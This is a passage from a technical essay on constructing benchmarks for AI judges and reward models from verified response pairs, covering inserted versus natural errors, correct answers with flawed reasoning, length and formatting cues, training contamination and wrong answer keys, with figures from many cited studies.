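The main argument against relying only on natural errors is that the verifier shows that the final answer is wrong but doesn't identify the mistakes in the response. Someone has to read the response to find them, and there may be more than one.

### Judges tested on both kinds

The best reviewing system that Teo and colleagues tested caught more than 70% of the contradictions inserted into papers' main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a concern similar to the stated error in 26% of cases and matched that error exactly in 16%. Factors other than the realism of the errors also contribute to this gap. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical maths and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning papers. Some of the withdrawal notes were vague, and the 70% figure covers only the most prominent contradictions.

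In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 similarly did substantially worse on 147 errors taken from published corrections than on errors made by replacing words. The researchers suggest that real corrections more often depend on background knowledge.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors with over 90% accuracy on inserted bugs had a precision below 10% on real software, so fewer than one in ten of their warnings were correct. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between inserted and real bugs. The result is less dramatic than it looks, though, because the rarity of real bugs can make precision this low on its own. If 1% of real code is faulty and a detector is right about 90% of both faulty and sound code, only 8% of its warnings will be correct, even if real bugs are no harder to find than inserted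 ones. Response pairs don't have this problem, because exactly one response in each is wrong.

Inserted errors aren't always easier. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that contractors had inserted with bugs that a model had made and a person had caught. The inserted ones were more severe on average and harder for people to find, partly because the natural ones had all been caught once already. The choice of bugs may also have affected which critic looked better. A critic trained mostly on inserted bugs missed far fewer of them than ChatGPT did, but on the natural bugs its reviews could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. (These are different measures, and a search procedure that produced longer reviews removed the disadvantage.)

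Xu and colleagues also found mixed results. For summaries, they used only natural errors that people had annotated. For question answering, they combined natural errors with responses deliberately made worse using a model. The table gives two-order accuracy.

| What the worse response gets wrong | Task and source of errors | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unsupported claims | Question answering, mixed | 84.4% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
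| Makes unsupported claims | Summaries, natural | 59.2% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| Leaves out information | Question answering, mixed | 48.4% | 41.2% | 39.6% |
| Leaves out information | Summaries, natural | 63.7% | 60.6% | 56.2% |

For unsupported claims, the judges did worse on the natural set than on inserted errors, but for omissions they did better. To make some of the inserted omissions, a model removed part of an answer and expanded the rest to keep the length similar, which may have hidden the gap unusually well. The tasks also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of inserting errors. But it suggests that no fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points, would convert a score on inserted errors into a score on natural ones.

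None of these experiments keeps the question and the generator the same, but a builder can do so with little extra work. Each mixed-outcome question already has a natural pair, and writing an error into a copy of the correct response creates a second. Any difference in a judge's accuracy between the two sets of pairs then comes from the errors. About a hundred questions would be enough to reveal a large difference.

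### Which to use, and what to check

Natural errors are better for measuring a judge's overall score and for ranking judges, because they are the mistakes the judge will face. Inserted errors are better for finding out which mistakes a judge misses, and are a reasonable substitute when natural errors are too rare to collect. Scores on the two kinds of error should stay separate. It helps to read about 50 failed responses first, then insert similar mistakes in similar proportions.

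Every inserted error should pass these checks:

1. The starting response is correct and fully answers the question.
2. The verifier accepts the original and rejects the altered version.
3. The error is of the intended type and matters to the user. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which covers medical answers, a model checks whether each inserted error could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.
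4. Everything that depends on the changed step is consistent with it, and the response contains no other error.
5. Nothing in the text gives the error away. *DebugBench* (2024) rules out comments that point to the bug, for example. Having the same model make a harmless edit to the correct response helps, because both responses then carry traces of editing.
6. Both responses still pass the first four checks after any shortening or reformatting.

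Models can do much of this checking, but a person should read a random sample of the finished pairs without seeing the labels. If the reader often can't tell which response is wrong, even with the answer key, the insertion method needs fixing.

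## Right final answers reached by wrong reasoning

The response labelled correct can contain mistakes too. Suppose a question asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. One response crosses out the 6 in the top and bottom and gets 1/4. Another repeatedly halves the top and bottom, which is a sound method, but makes a mistake at the last step and gets 1/3. The verifier compares only the final answers with the key, so it accepts the first response and rejects the second. A judge that reads the working may well prefer the second response and will lose a point. A judge that works out 1/4 itself and picks the response with that answer gains the point without reading either argument.

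The label therefore means only that the final answer matches the key, which is less than most people mean by a correct response. How much this matters depends on how often generators reach the right answer through bad reasoning and how bad that reasoning is.

### How many correct answers are guesses

Guessing is easiest on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a generator solves a question with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks an option at random. With ten options, it is right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and 0.07/0.37 = 19% of its correct answers are guesses. With four options, 0.175/0.475 = 37% of its correct answers are guesses.

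Keeping only questions with both correct and incorrect responses can greatly increase the share of correct answers that are guesses. Real generators fall between two extremes. At one extreme, the generator has a 30% chance of working out the answer on every attempt at every question, and the selection doesn't change the share. At the other, it always works out the answer to 30% of the questions and only guesses at the rest. The builder then discards the first group because all its responses are correct, so every remaining response labelled correct is a guess.

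PPE's filter, which normally requires at least 4 correct responses out of 32, removes some of these questions. The last two columns of the table show what happens to questions the generator always guesses on.

| Answer format | Share of correct answers that are guesses | Mixed outcome in 32 attempts | At least 4 correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 37% | almost 100% | 97% |
| Ten options | 19% | 97% | 40% |
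| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.2% | 3% | almost 0% |

The floor removes more than half of the pure guesswork when there are ten options, but hardly any when there are four, as in GPQA. Requiring 16 correct responses would remove over 99% of it even with four options. However, this would also discard hard questions that the generator solves properly but only occasionally, and a generator that can rule out two of the four options would still often pass.

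### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

Bad reasoning is also common on problems that aren't multiple choice. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took problems from four maths datasets and had 12 open models solve them. Another model divided the solutions into steps of similar size. The finished set has 3,400 solutions, half with correct final answers.

Experts with doctoral-level training in maths then looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. They didn't mark the later steps because it is debatable whether a step that builds on an error is correct. For example, if one step gives x as 2 when it should be 3, the next may apply valid algebra to the wrong value. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of the solutions overall.

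| Source dataset | Level | Solutions with a correct final answer | Of these, with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

The lower rows are probably the better guide for builders, because mixed-outcome questions are hard for the generator by design. But the experts also counted missing justifications as errors, so many of the solutions they marked as flawed didn't reach the right answer by luck. Discarding some solutions may have lowered the measured error rates. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts all agreed on 80% of the sound solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones, so the discarded solutions probably contained more errors than the rest.

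### Newer models, and what counts as an error

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

The researchers then checked how each error affected the solution. Eight were in exploratory work or were repaired later, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips that didn't affect the requested answer. Only two of the 154 solutions, about 1%, rested on a bad argument.

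One of these two questions asked, in part, whether a certain quantity goes up or down when a violin is fitted with a mute. The AI model reasoned about an amplitude, which goes down, when it should have reasoned about a resonance frequency, which also goes down. The other question asked how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The AI model wrongly concluded that the values come in identical pairs. Two of them are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. Both answers were easy to get right by luck, because one was a choice between two directions and the other was a small whole number.

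Other recent figures are higher. In *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 18 experts checked responses to university-level science and engineering problems and found that 17% had a correct answer with a flawed derivation. However, the final dataset contains only responses on which a model checker gave conflicting verdicts across eight attempts. If the 17% comes from these responses, as seems likely, the rate among ordinary responses could be quite different.

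The choice of generator also matters, because one that skips steps may be fine for testing answers but poor for testing arguments. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Automatic measurements of flawed reasoning need particular care. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used an automatic score and classed 55% of correct GSM8K answers from three small models as flawed. In ProcessBench, experts found flawed reasoning in only 3.5% of correct GSM8K answers, from generators that included versions of two of the same models. The automatic score therefore probably produced most of the 55% by mislabelling sound reasoning.

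Builders most need to know the share of responses whose answer depends on the error. This share may be low for current models on open questions, but the only evidence is one study of 154 solutions. Builders can estimate it better by reading 50 of their own "correct" responses than by relying on any published figure.

### Answers that are hard to guess

The easiest remedy is to ask questions whose answers are hard to reach by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing rarely works. Builders can also avoid questions whose answer is yes or no, a direction, or a small count, or they can ask for a second quantity that depends on the method.

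A model can find the right answer by an argument that proves nothing. For example, many inequality problems ask for the best possible constant, and trying a few values often reveals it. According to *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of final answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed a check of their steps. The check used model judges and a demanding standard of proof, so the 6.0% is weak evidence of how often a typical correct answer is lucky.

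Repeated sampling doesn't help either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that flawed solutions with correct answers persisted when models made more attempts. These solutions especially affected measures that count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. A builder who keeps sampling a hard question until one response matches the answer key likewise risks labeling a flawed solution as correct.

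### Marking the steps by hand

Experts can find wrong reasoning directly by checking each step, but this is slow. *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each. Its rule is stricter than ProcessBench's because it also counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. That suits olympiad grading, but it can mean that six steps are labeled wrong because of one mistake.

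Experts also agree more often that a solution contains an error than on where the error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on the exact step. To build a response pair, it is enough to know whether the answer still follows once the error is fixed. But Yeadon and colleagues didn't ask annotators to judge how much each step mattered to the answer, because they expected such judgements to be less reliable. A builder can reduce this risk by asking annotators only about responses already found to contain an error, and dropping any that remain in doubt.

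### Several model reviewers

Models can do this checking far more cheaply, and several reviewers may catch what one misses. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models independently list the faults in a solution, then merged the lists or had the models debate them. Together, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b beat Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points at finding the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. The three copies cost 8% to 16% as much as Opus. GPT-5.4 alone did better than they did, so a panel isn't always better than the best single reviewer.

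A sensible rule is to keep a "correct" response only if every reviewer accepts it. Suppose 16% of these responses contain an error, and each of three reviewers misses half of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound responses. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the share of kept responses with an error falls to 3%. The rule also discards 27% of the sound responses, but these are easy to replace. Shared mistakes shrink the gain, as they do when models label facts, so reviewers from different developers are more useful than three copies of one model.

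Cheap models may not be good enough to review proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three, including gpt-oss-120b, but abandoned the idea because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' work. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found model graders too lenient with university-level proofs. They gave some credit for almost any coherent mathematics, even when it was irrelevant to the problem.

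Reviewers shouldn't see the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answer and warned them that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. The models then caught far more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but no more in solutions with correct answers. In a second experiment, the researchers told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was the known correct one. In 98 of the 177 cases (55%) where a model had previously found the exact first error without being shown any answer, it now accepted the solution. A reviewer who knows that a response matches the key is likely to excuse errors in its reasoning in the same way.

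### Proofs graded by experts

A question that asks for a proof may have no final answer to guess. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it. In four weeks, the judges graded 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

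(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. A pair made from two such proofs then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong label. If two judges grade every proof and the builder drops those on which they disagree, only about 0.3% of the remaining labels are wrong.

Human judges can share mistakes too. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. Both judges may miss a subtle error, so the true error rate is probably above 5%.

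### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. This makes the label as close to certain as a label can get for the formal statement. There have been loopholes around the kernel, though. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let at least three faulty proofs by one model appear to succeed. Builders should use a current version and reject proofs that add their own axioms.

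The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. For example, Lean's natural numbers include 0 but no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n looks true but is false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when n = 0. A translator can also drop part of the question, such as asking when equality holds in an inequality, or add conditions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory conditions, so the theorem becomes trivial to prove.

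Such mismatches are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean datasets and got 4,833 warnings. Many of these concern copies of the same problem or may be false alarms, but Lean confirmed a fault in about 400 cases.

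Models aren't reliable at spotting these mismatches either. An automatic judge rated about 97% of one system's translations of miniF2F as faithful, but human checkers working for Ospanov and colleagues accepted about 66%. For another system, the figures were 98% and about 89%. A person who knows Lean should therefore compare every formal statement with its question, which is still much less work than checking every proof.

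When the judge reads ordinary prose, a formal proof in Lean is excellent evidence that the answer key is right, but weaker evidence that the response argued for it properly. Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, and whoever translated the prose into Lean may have repaired a gap in the argument.

### When both responses are flawed

After these checks, some pairs will still have one response with a wrong answer and one with a right answer but flawed reasoning. How to handle these pairs depends on the flaw and on the judge's instructions.

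If the flaw doesn't affect the answer, the pair can stay, because the flawed response is still better than one that gets the answer wrong. Most cases with current models are of this kind, according to figures from Yeadon and colleagues.

If the final answer depends on the flaw in the reasoning, the pair is usable only when the judge is told to decide by the final answer alone. That instruction is reasonable for some uses, such as picking the answer to show a user who won't read the working. If the judge is supposed to assess reasoning, the pair should be dropped, because choosing either response wouldn't show whether the judge had reasoned well.

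Allowing a tie is useful for testing whether a judge can recognise that both responses fail. The judge should then have the option "neither is acceptable" on every pair, because offering it only where both responses may fail would reveal which pairs those are. Those pairs need expert labels for the reasoning in both responses, and a separate score.

To test directly whether a judge can assess reasoning, a builder can pair two responses that both reach the right answer, one through a valid argument and the other through a flawed argument that got there by luck. Checking the final answers against the key can't separate the two. The flaw has to be serious, because smaller differences in quality are hard to label. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026), a model compared the reasoning in responses with correct answers, and more than half of the comparisons ended in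 ties, although in some of these ties the two responses were identical.

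## Removing length, format and style cues to the label

Even when every label is right, a judge may find the correct response without checking either one. If the correct responses in a set tend to be shorter or have more headings, a judge that prefers such responses scores higher. Cut-off responses are an even clearer cue. When a generator reaches its length limit halfway through a solution, the verifier finds no answer and marks the response incorrect, so a judge only has to notice the missing ending. If the two responses come from different models, a judge may also recognise the better model's style.

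Judges do respond to these cues. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. The share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time, so it wasn't clearly easier to read.

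The judges had different length biases. Llama 3.3 70B favoured answers expanded to nearly three times their original length (a score of 0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (0.12 in the other direction). But all five chose a complete response over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time. A cue to the label therefore raises the scores of judges whose biases match it and lowers the scores of the others, which can change their ranking.

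### Picking by length

The easiest test for a length cue is to score a rule that always picks the longer response, as if it were a judge. A score near 50% is good. A score far below 50% is as bad as one far above it, because a rule that always picks the shorter response would then do well.

Frick and colleagues included this rule among the judges they ran on PPE. The table compares it with the best of the other 15 judges on each source dataset. The scores for choosing the shorter response are 1 minus those for choosing the longer one, a calculation that ignores pairs of equal length.

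| Source dataset | Always pick the longer | Always pick the shorter | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| MATH | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| IFEval | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | **0.31** | **0.69** | 0.74 |

On MBPP-Plus, only one judge, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, beats the rule of picking the shorter response. Its developers trained this reward model on data meant to counter judges' biases. The next best judge, Athene-RM-70B, scores 0.68, and most of the others score below 0.60.

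The ranking on MBPP-Plus also looks odd. OffsetBias comes first there but 13th of 15 on MMLU-Pro, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge on MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, scores only 0.54. MBPP-Plus probably measures partly whether a judge can avoid favoring a response because it is longer.

Frick and colleagues may have accidentally strengthened the length cue. Some generators kept writing almost identical programs, so the researchers prompted them to add comments explaining each part of the code, which made the responses longer and more varied. It isn't clear why the incorrect responses were longer. Perhaps the generators explained more when their confidence was lower, or wrote more complicated code. The cue was present even though each pair came from a single generator, so using one generator per pair doesn't remove it.

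The cue is reversed in PPE's human votes, where the longer response won about 60% of the votes that weren't ties. A reward model that learned to favour length from such votes would lose points on the code pairs, even if it could read code well.

### A classifier for the other cues

A length rule can't detect a cue in the formatting or wording. For those, the builder can measure a dozen or so features of each response, such as its length, its number of headings, bullet points and comments, and whether it ends in a complete sentence. A simple classifier then predicts the label from the differences between the two responses:

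P(response 1 is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)),

where s is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by a weight that the classifier learns. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the classifier can't use their order. It should be tested on questions it didn't see in training, and all the pairs from one question should stay together. Otherwise it may just remember the question. If it gets 65% right on new questions, the features reveal a good deal about the label, although none of them says anything about correctness.

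The classifier can only use features that someone thought to measure. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for others. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The system tests every pattern on one part of the data and retests the promising ones on another part. The second test matters because, among 95 useless patterns, about five would pass a 5% significance test by chance. (The first test also corrects for the number of patterns.)

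### The judge without the question

Some cues are too subtle for a list of features, but a language model may still pick up on them. To test for these, the builder can show a judge both responses without the question. If the judge still picks the correct one more often than chance, the responses themselves must contain cues to the label.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of a small reward model that picked the best of 16 solutions to maths problems. Without any selection, the generator averaged 64.4% on four datasets. Selection by the reward model raised accuracy to 66.5% with the question in its input and 66.1% without it, so most of the small gain remained when the question was removed. Removing half of a solution's steps generally changed the reward model's scores more than removing the question did, which again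 shows how much completeness matters.

The paper concludes that reward models score solutions more on coherence than on whether they answer the question. That is plausible, but maths solutions usually repeat the important parts of the question, so a reward model can often check the arithmetic without being given the question. Putting random numbers into the question also changed the scores considerably, so the scores did depend on it.

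A judge that scores high without seeing the question may be relying on a surface cue, but the score alone doesn't prove it. A stricter test also replaces every number and formula in the responses with a placeholder. The judge can still see the layout, length and tone, but it has little left to check. If it still scores above 50%, the builder should look for a cue.

### Comparing results by subset

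All these tests should be run separately for each subject, source dataset and generator, because an average can hide a strong cue in one of them. On PPE, the longer-response rule scores 0.46 averaged over the five source datasets, which is close to chance, but only 0.31 on code.

Average lengths can hide even more. In JudgeBench, the correct responses average 562.29 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.16. Tan and colleagues conclude that their procedure effectively removes length bias. The figures are encouraging, but they cover all 350 pairs together, and there are two ways in which a cue could survive:

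- **Subsets can cancel out.** If correct responses are 100 tokens shorter in every maths pair and 100 tokens longer in every coding pair, the averages are equal when there are as many pairs of each kind. A judge that prefers short maths and long code would still get every pair right.
- **A few large differences can offset many small ones.** Suppose the correct response is 10 tokens shorter in 90 pairs and 90 tokens longer in the other 10. The averages are again equal, but always picking the shorter response is right 90% of the time.

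It is better to report how often the length rule is right in each subset. In small subsets, this can reveal only strong cues. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs, and a useless rule could easily score anywhere from 35% to 65% on a set that small.

Ravuru and Srivastava searched each part of RewardBench 2 separately and found different cues in each.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Patterns that predicted the label |
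|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | Mostly length and formatting |
| Maths | An opening in the style of a teacher |
| Factuality | Markdown headings |
| Ties (several answers are right) | Length |
| Safety | Apologetic refusals |
| Precise instruction following | None of the 95 candidates |

Some of the patterns in the table belong in the data. Declining a dangerous request may be what makes a response correct, so removing refusals from the safety pairs would remove the behavior being tested. Headings don't affect whether a claim is true, so the builder should balance them between correct and incorrect responses.

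The search also doesn't show whether any judge uses these patterns. In a separate experiment on pairs of sentences, one pattern multiplied the odds of a certain label by about ten, but neither of the two classifiers trained on the data relied on it. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the data is free of cues either, because some cues, such as a confident tone, are hard to express as a line of code.

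### Removing a cue without changing the content

The safest remedy is to choose different pairs, because this leaves the responses unchanged. If a question has 16 correct and 16 incorrect responses, they form 256 possible pairs, and some will probably be close in length. When there are too few responses to match, the builder can balance the set instead. Suppose the correct response is shorter in 690 of 1,000 pairs. Keeping the other 310 and a random 310 of the 690 leaves 620 pairs on which choosing by length alone scores 50%.

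Another option is to keep all 1,000 pairs and average two accuracies, one for the pairs where the correct response is shorter and one for the pairs where it is longer. A judge that always picks the shorter response gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its average is 50%. This method also works on sets that others have already published.

However, models often write more when they lose track of a problem, and matching on length removes many of those failures from the test. When the error is an omission, the shorter length may be part of the error. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy on the original pairs alongside accuracy on the balanced ones.

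Truncating the longer response is a bad way to remove a length cue, because the cut-off ending shows which response was truncated. In *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a model lengthened the incorrect responses in RewardBench, and a Llama judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5%. Truncating those responses to about their original length lowered the rate to 24.6%. A Mistral judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 65.7%, then fell to 29.9%, below its starting point. The cut-off endings probably made the incorrect responses easier to spot.

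#### Rewriting both responses

Formatting is easier to remove than length, and a program can remove much of it. The builder has to write the program carefully, because an asterisk can mean bold text or multiplication, and indentation changes what Python code does. To even out tone and wording, the builder needs a model to rewrite both responses in the same style. The instructions should be the same for both responses and shouldn't indicate which one is correct.

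A rewrite can also repair the error or introduce another one. Lai and colleagues had a model rewrite JudgeBench's incorrect responses to make them more tempting, while keeping the answers the same as far as possible. According to a second model, the share of pairs in which both responses gave the same answer rose slightly, from 6.6% of the original pairs to 8.5% of a sample of rewritten ones. The next step made the problem worse, because selecting pairs that fool a judge also selects pairs with nothing wrong in the "incorrect" response. Lai and colleagues kept the 1,341 rewritten pairs that one strong judge got wrong in both orders, and the final manual check removed 163 of them (12%) because the two answers agreed.

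Besides running the verifier again, it helps to have a model compare each rewritten maths solution with the original step by step.

For some tasks, the builder can make surface cues useless without editing the responses, by writing two versions of the question, such as "sort the list in ascending order" and "sort the list in descending order", and using the same two responses for both. Each response is correct for one version, so any rule based only on the responses scores exactly 50%. The drawback is that the pairs cover only one kind of error, a response that correctly answers a different question.

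### Questions and pairs seen in training

A judge may also get a label right because the material was in its training data. If it has memorized the labels of 20% of the pairs and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, eight points above its accuracy on the pairs it hasn't memorized.

RewardBench's maths and coding pairs are the best-known suspected case. The top score on them had reached 97% by late 2024, but the top reward models scored only 64% on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues blame contamination because developers widely used PRM800K, the source of the maths pairs, to train reward models. They didn't test this directly, and a reward model could also have learned to recognise the style of the reference answers, which were always the correct responses in the maths pairs.

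A judge may have been trained on the pairs themselves or only on the source questions and answers. Writing new responses to the same questions makes memorized pairs useless, but the judge can still use memorized answers. This is hardly a problem for factual questions, because judging them requires knowing facts. For maths and code, relying on memorized answers inflates the judge's test results compared with how it will do on problems nobody has solved yet.

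To check for memorization, the builder can first test the judge on new responses from the same generator. If accuracy falls, the judge may have memorized the old pairs. The builder can then change the numbers in the questions and recalculate the answers. If accuracy falls again, the judge may have memorized the answer key.

Newly published problems avoid most exposure during training, and they can also be used to test for it. Suppose a judge scores 10 points lower on problems published after its training cutoff than on older ones. The new problems may be harder, so the builder needs to compare it with a second judge whose training ended before either group was published. If the second judge scores 3 points lower on the new problems, difficulty explains about 3 points of the first judge's drop, and exposure may explain the other 7.

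Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for PPE and point out that their method works on any new dataset with a verifier. A builder can therefore publish the code that makes the pairs, keep some pairs private, and rerun the code every few months on the latest problems.

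## Finding wrong labels in a finished set

A set free of surface cues can still contain wrong labels, because the answer key can be wrong. In one JudgeBench question, a hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 m. The prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, where y is its height and x is the horizontal distance, both in metres. The question asks for the length of this path.

The prey lands when y = 0, which gives x = 90. The slope of the curve is −2x/45, so the length is

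∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx = (45/4) × (4√17 + ln(4 + √17)) ≈ 209.1 m.

MMLU-Pro lists 209.1 m as option F, but its key is B, 198.7 m. You can tell the key is wrong without doing the integral, because the straight line from the hawk to the landing point is √(90² + 180²) ≈ 201.2 m long, and no path can be shorter.

Both responses in the JudgeBench pair set up the right integral but don't work it out. One gives 198.7 m and the other 202.7 m. JudgeBench labels 198.7 m correct because it matches the answer key. A judge that calculates 209.1 m has no correct response to pick, and it loses a point if it picks the closer answer, 202.7 m.

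Land and Bikel traced the question to SciBench, a set of university science problems, where the answer is 209.1 m. The error appeared when the builders of MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question, using a language model to write the incorrect options. Tan and colleagues accepted MMLU-Pro's answer key, and their second check used the same key.

Conversions like this cause other faults too. One virology question originally had four options, and the keyed answer is that viruses most often kill cells by triggering apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. MMLU-Pro added an option describing cells that burst as the virus multiplies, which would also be correct according to many textbooks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes original MMLU questions that lost their correct option when someone cut five options to four, and a Thai exam question whose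 right answer disappeared because scanning software misread the numeral seven as three.

Some errors come from the source dataset. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150, which would be right if Nancy ate only one a day. A later multiple-choice version has the same wrong key, and 240 isn't among its options.

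### Why selection concentrates wrong keys

Wrong keys are more common among mixed-outcome questions than in the source dataset when the generator is consistent on sound questions and less consistent on faulty ones. As an illustration, suppose that 3% of the keys are wrong and that the generator answers each question eight times. Each response has a 98% chance of being right if the key is sound, and a 20% chance of matching the key if it is wrong. The probability of a mixed outcome is

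- 1 − 0.98⁸ − 0.02⁸ ≈ 0.149 for a question with a sound key, and
- 1 − 0.2⁸ − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.832 for a question with a wrong key.

The share of mixed-outcome questions with a wrong key is therefore

(0.03 × 0.832) / (0.03 × 0.832 + 0.97 × 0.149) ≈ 0.15.

Selection has turned 3% into about 15%. In most of these questions, the response labelled incorrect is the one with the right answer.

The 3% rate is a realistic starting point. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimated error rates of at least 3.3% on average across ten standard test sets and 6.49% for MMLU. The other two rates are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table varies only the generator's accuracy on sound questions.

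| Chance of being right on a sound question | Sound questions kept | Wrong-key questions kept | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 83% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 57% | 83% | 4% |
| 98% | 15% | 83% | 15% |
| 99% | 8% | 83% | 25% |

Wrong-key questions therefore become concentrated mainly in datasets that are easy for the generator. Even there, the concentration disappears if the generator almost never matches a wrong key. If it does so 2% of the time instead of 20%, a wrong-key question is exactly as likely to survive as a sound one, and the share of wrong-key questions stays at 3%.

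Dropping the easiest questions, as PPE does, protects against a verifier's occasional errors but can make this problem worse. Under the same assumptions as before, a rule that requires 4 to 28 correct responses out of 32 keeps 91% of the wrong-key questions and only 0.4% of the sound ones, so about 88% of the remaining questions would have wrong keys. This wouldn't happen in PPE, because many sound questions were hard for its generators, but it could if someone applied the rule to an old dataset with a 2026 model.

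The best measurements of this effect come from images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. By one of these relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got "wrong", the figure is 61%. Guo gives a general formula:

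share of wrong labels among kept items = (share of wrong labels at the start × share of wrongly labelled items kept) / share of all items kept.

The filter kept 3.8% of all images but about 21% of the wrongly labelled ones. Since 11.1% of all images were wrongly labelled, about 61% of the images it kept had wrong labels (0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038 ≈ 0.61).

Guo's formula also applies to response pairs, but the 61% figure doesn't, because Guo's filter keeps only items with no correct response, which a pair builder throws away. Careful review may also remove the extra wrong labels that filtering leaves in a set. ImageNet-A's builders kept only images that a classifier got wrong, and people then picked out the clear ones by hand. Guo found about 10% wrong labels in ImageNet-A, no more than in ImageNet itself, and the hand selection probably helped.

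### An audit of seven test sets

Land and Bikel's May 2026 audit is the most thorough search for wrong labels in test sets for AI judges. They ran 114 models, including six reward models, on 20,986 items from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions.

They looked for items on which stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones do. On hard questions, weak models guess whether or not the label is correct. Strong models do better than guessing when the label is correct, but tend to reject it when it is wrong.

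To measure this, they used item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human exams. It describes each item by a curve that gives the probability that a model agrees with the label:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor c is the probability for a very weak model, and the ceiling d is the probability for a very strong one.

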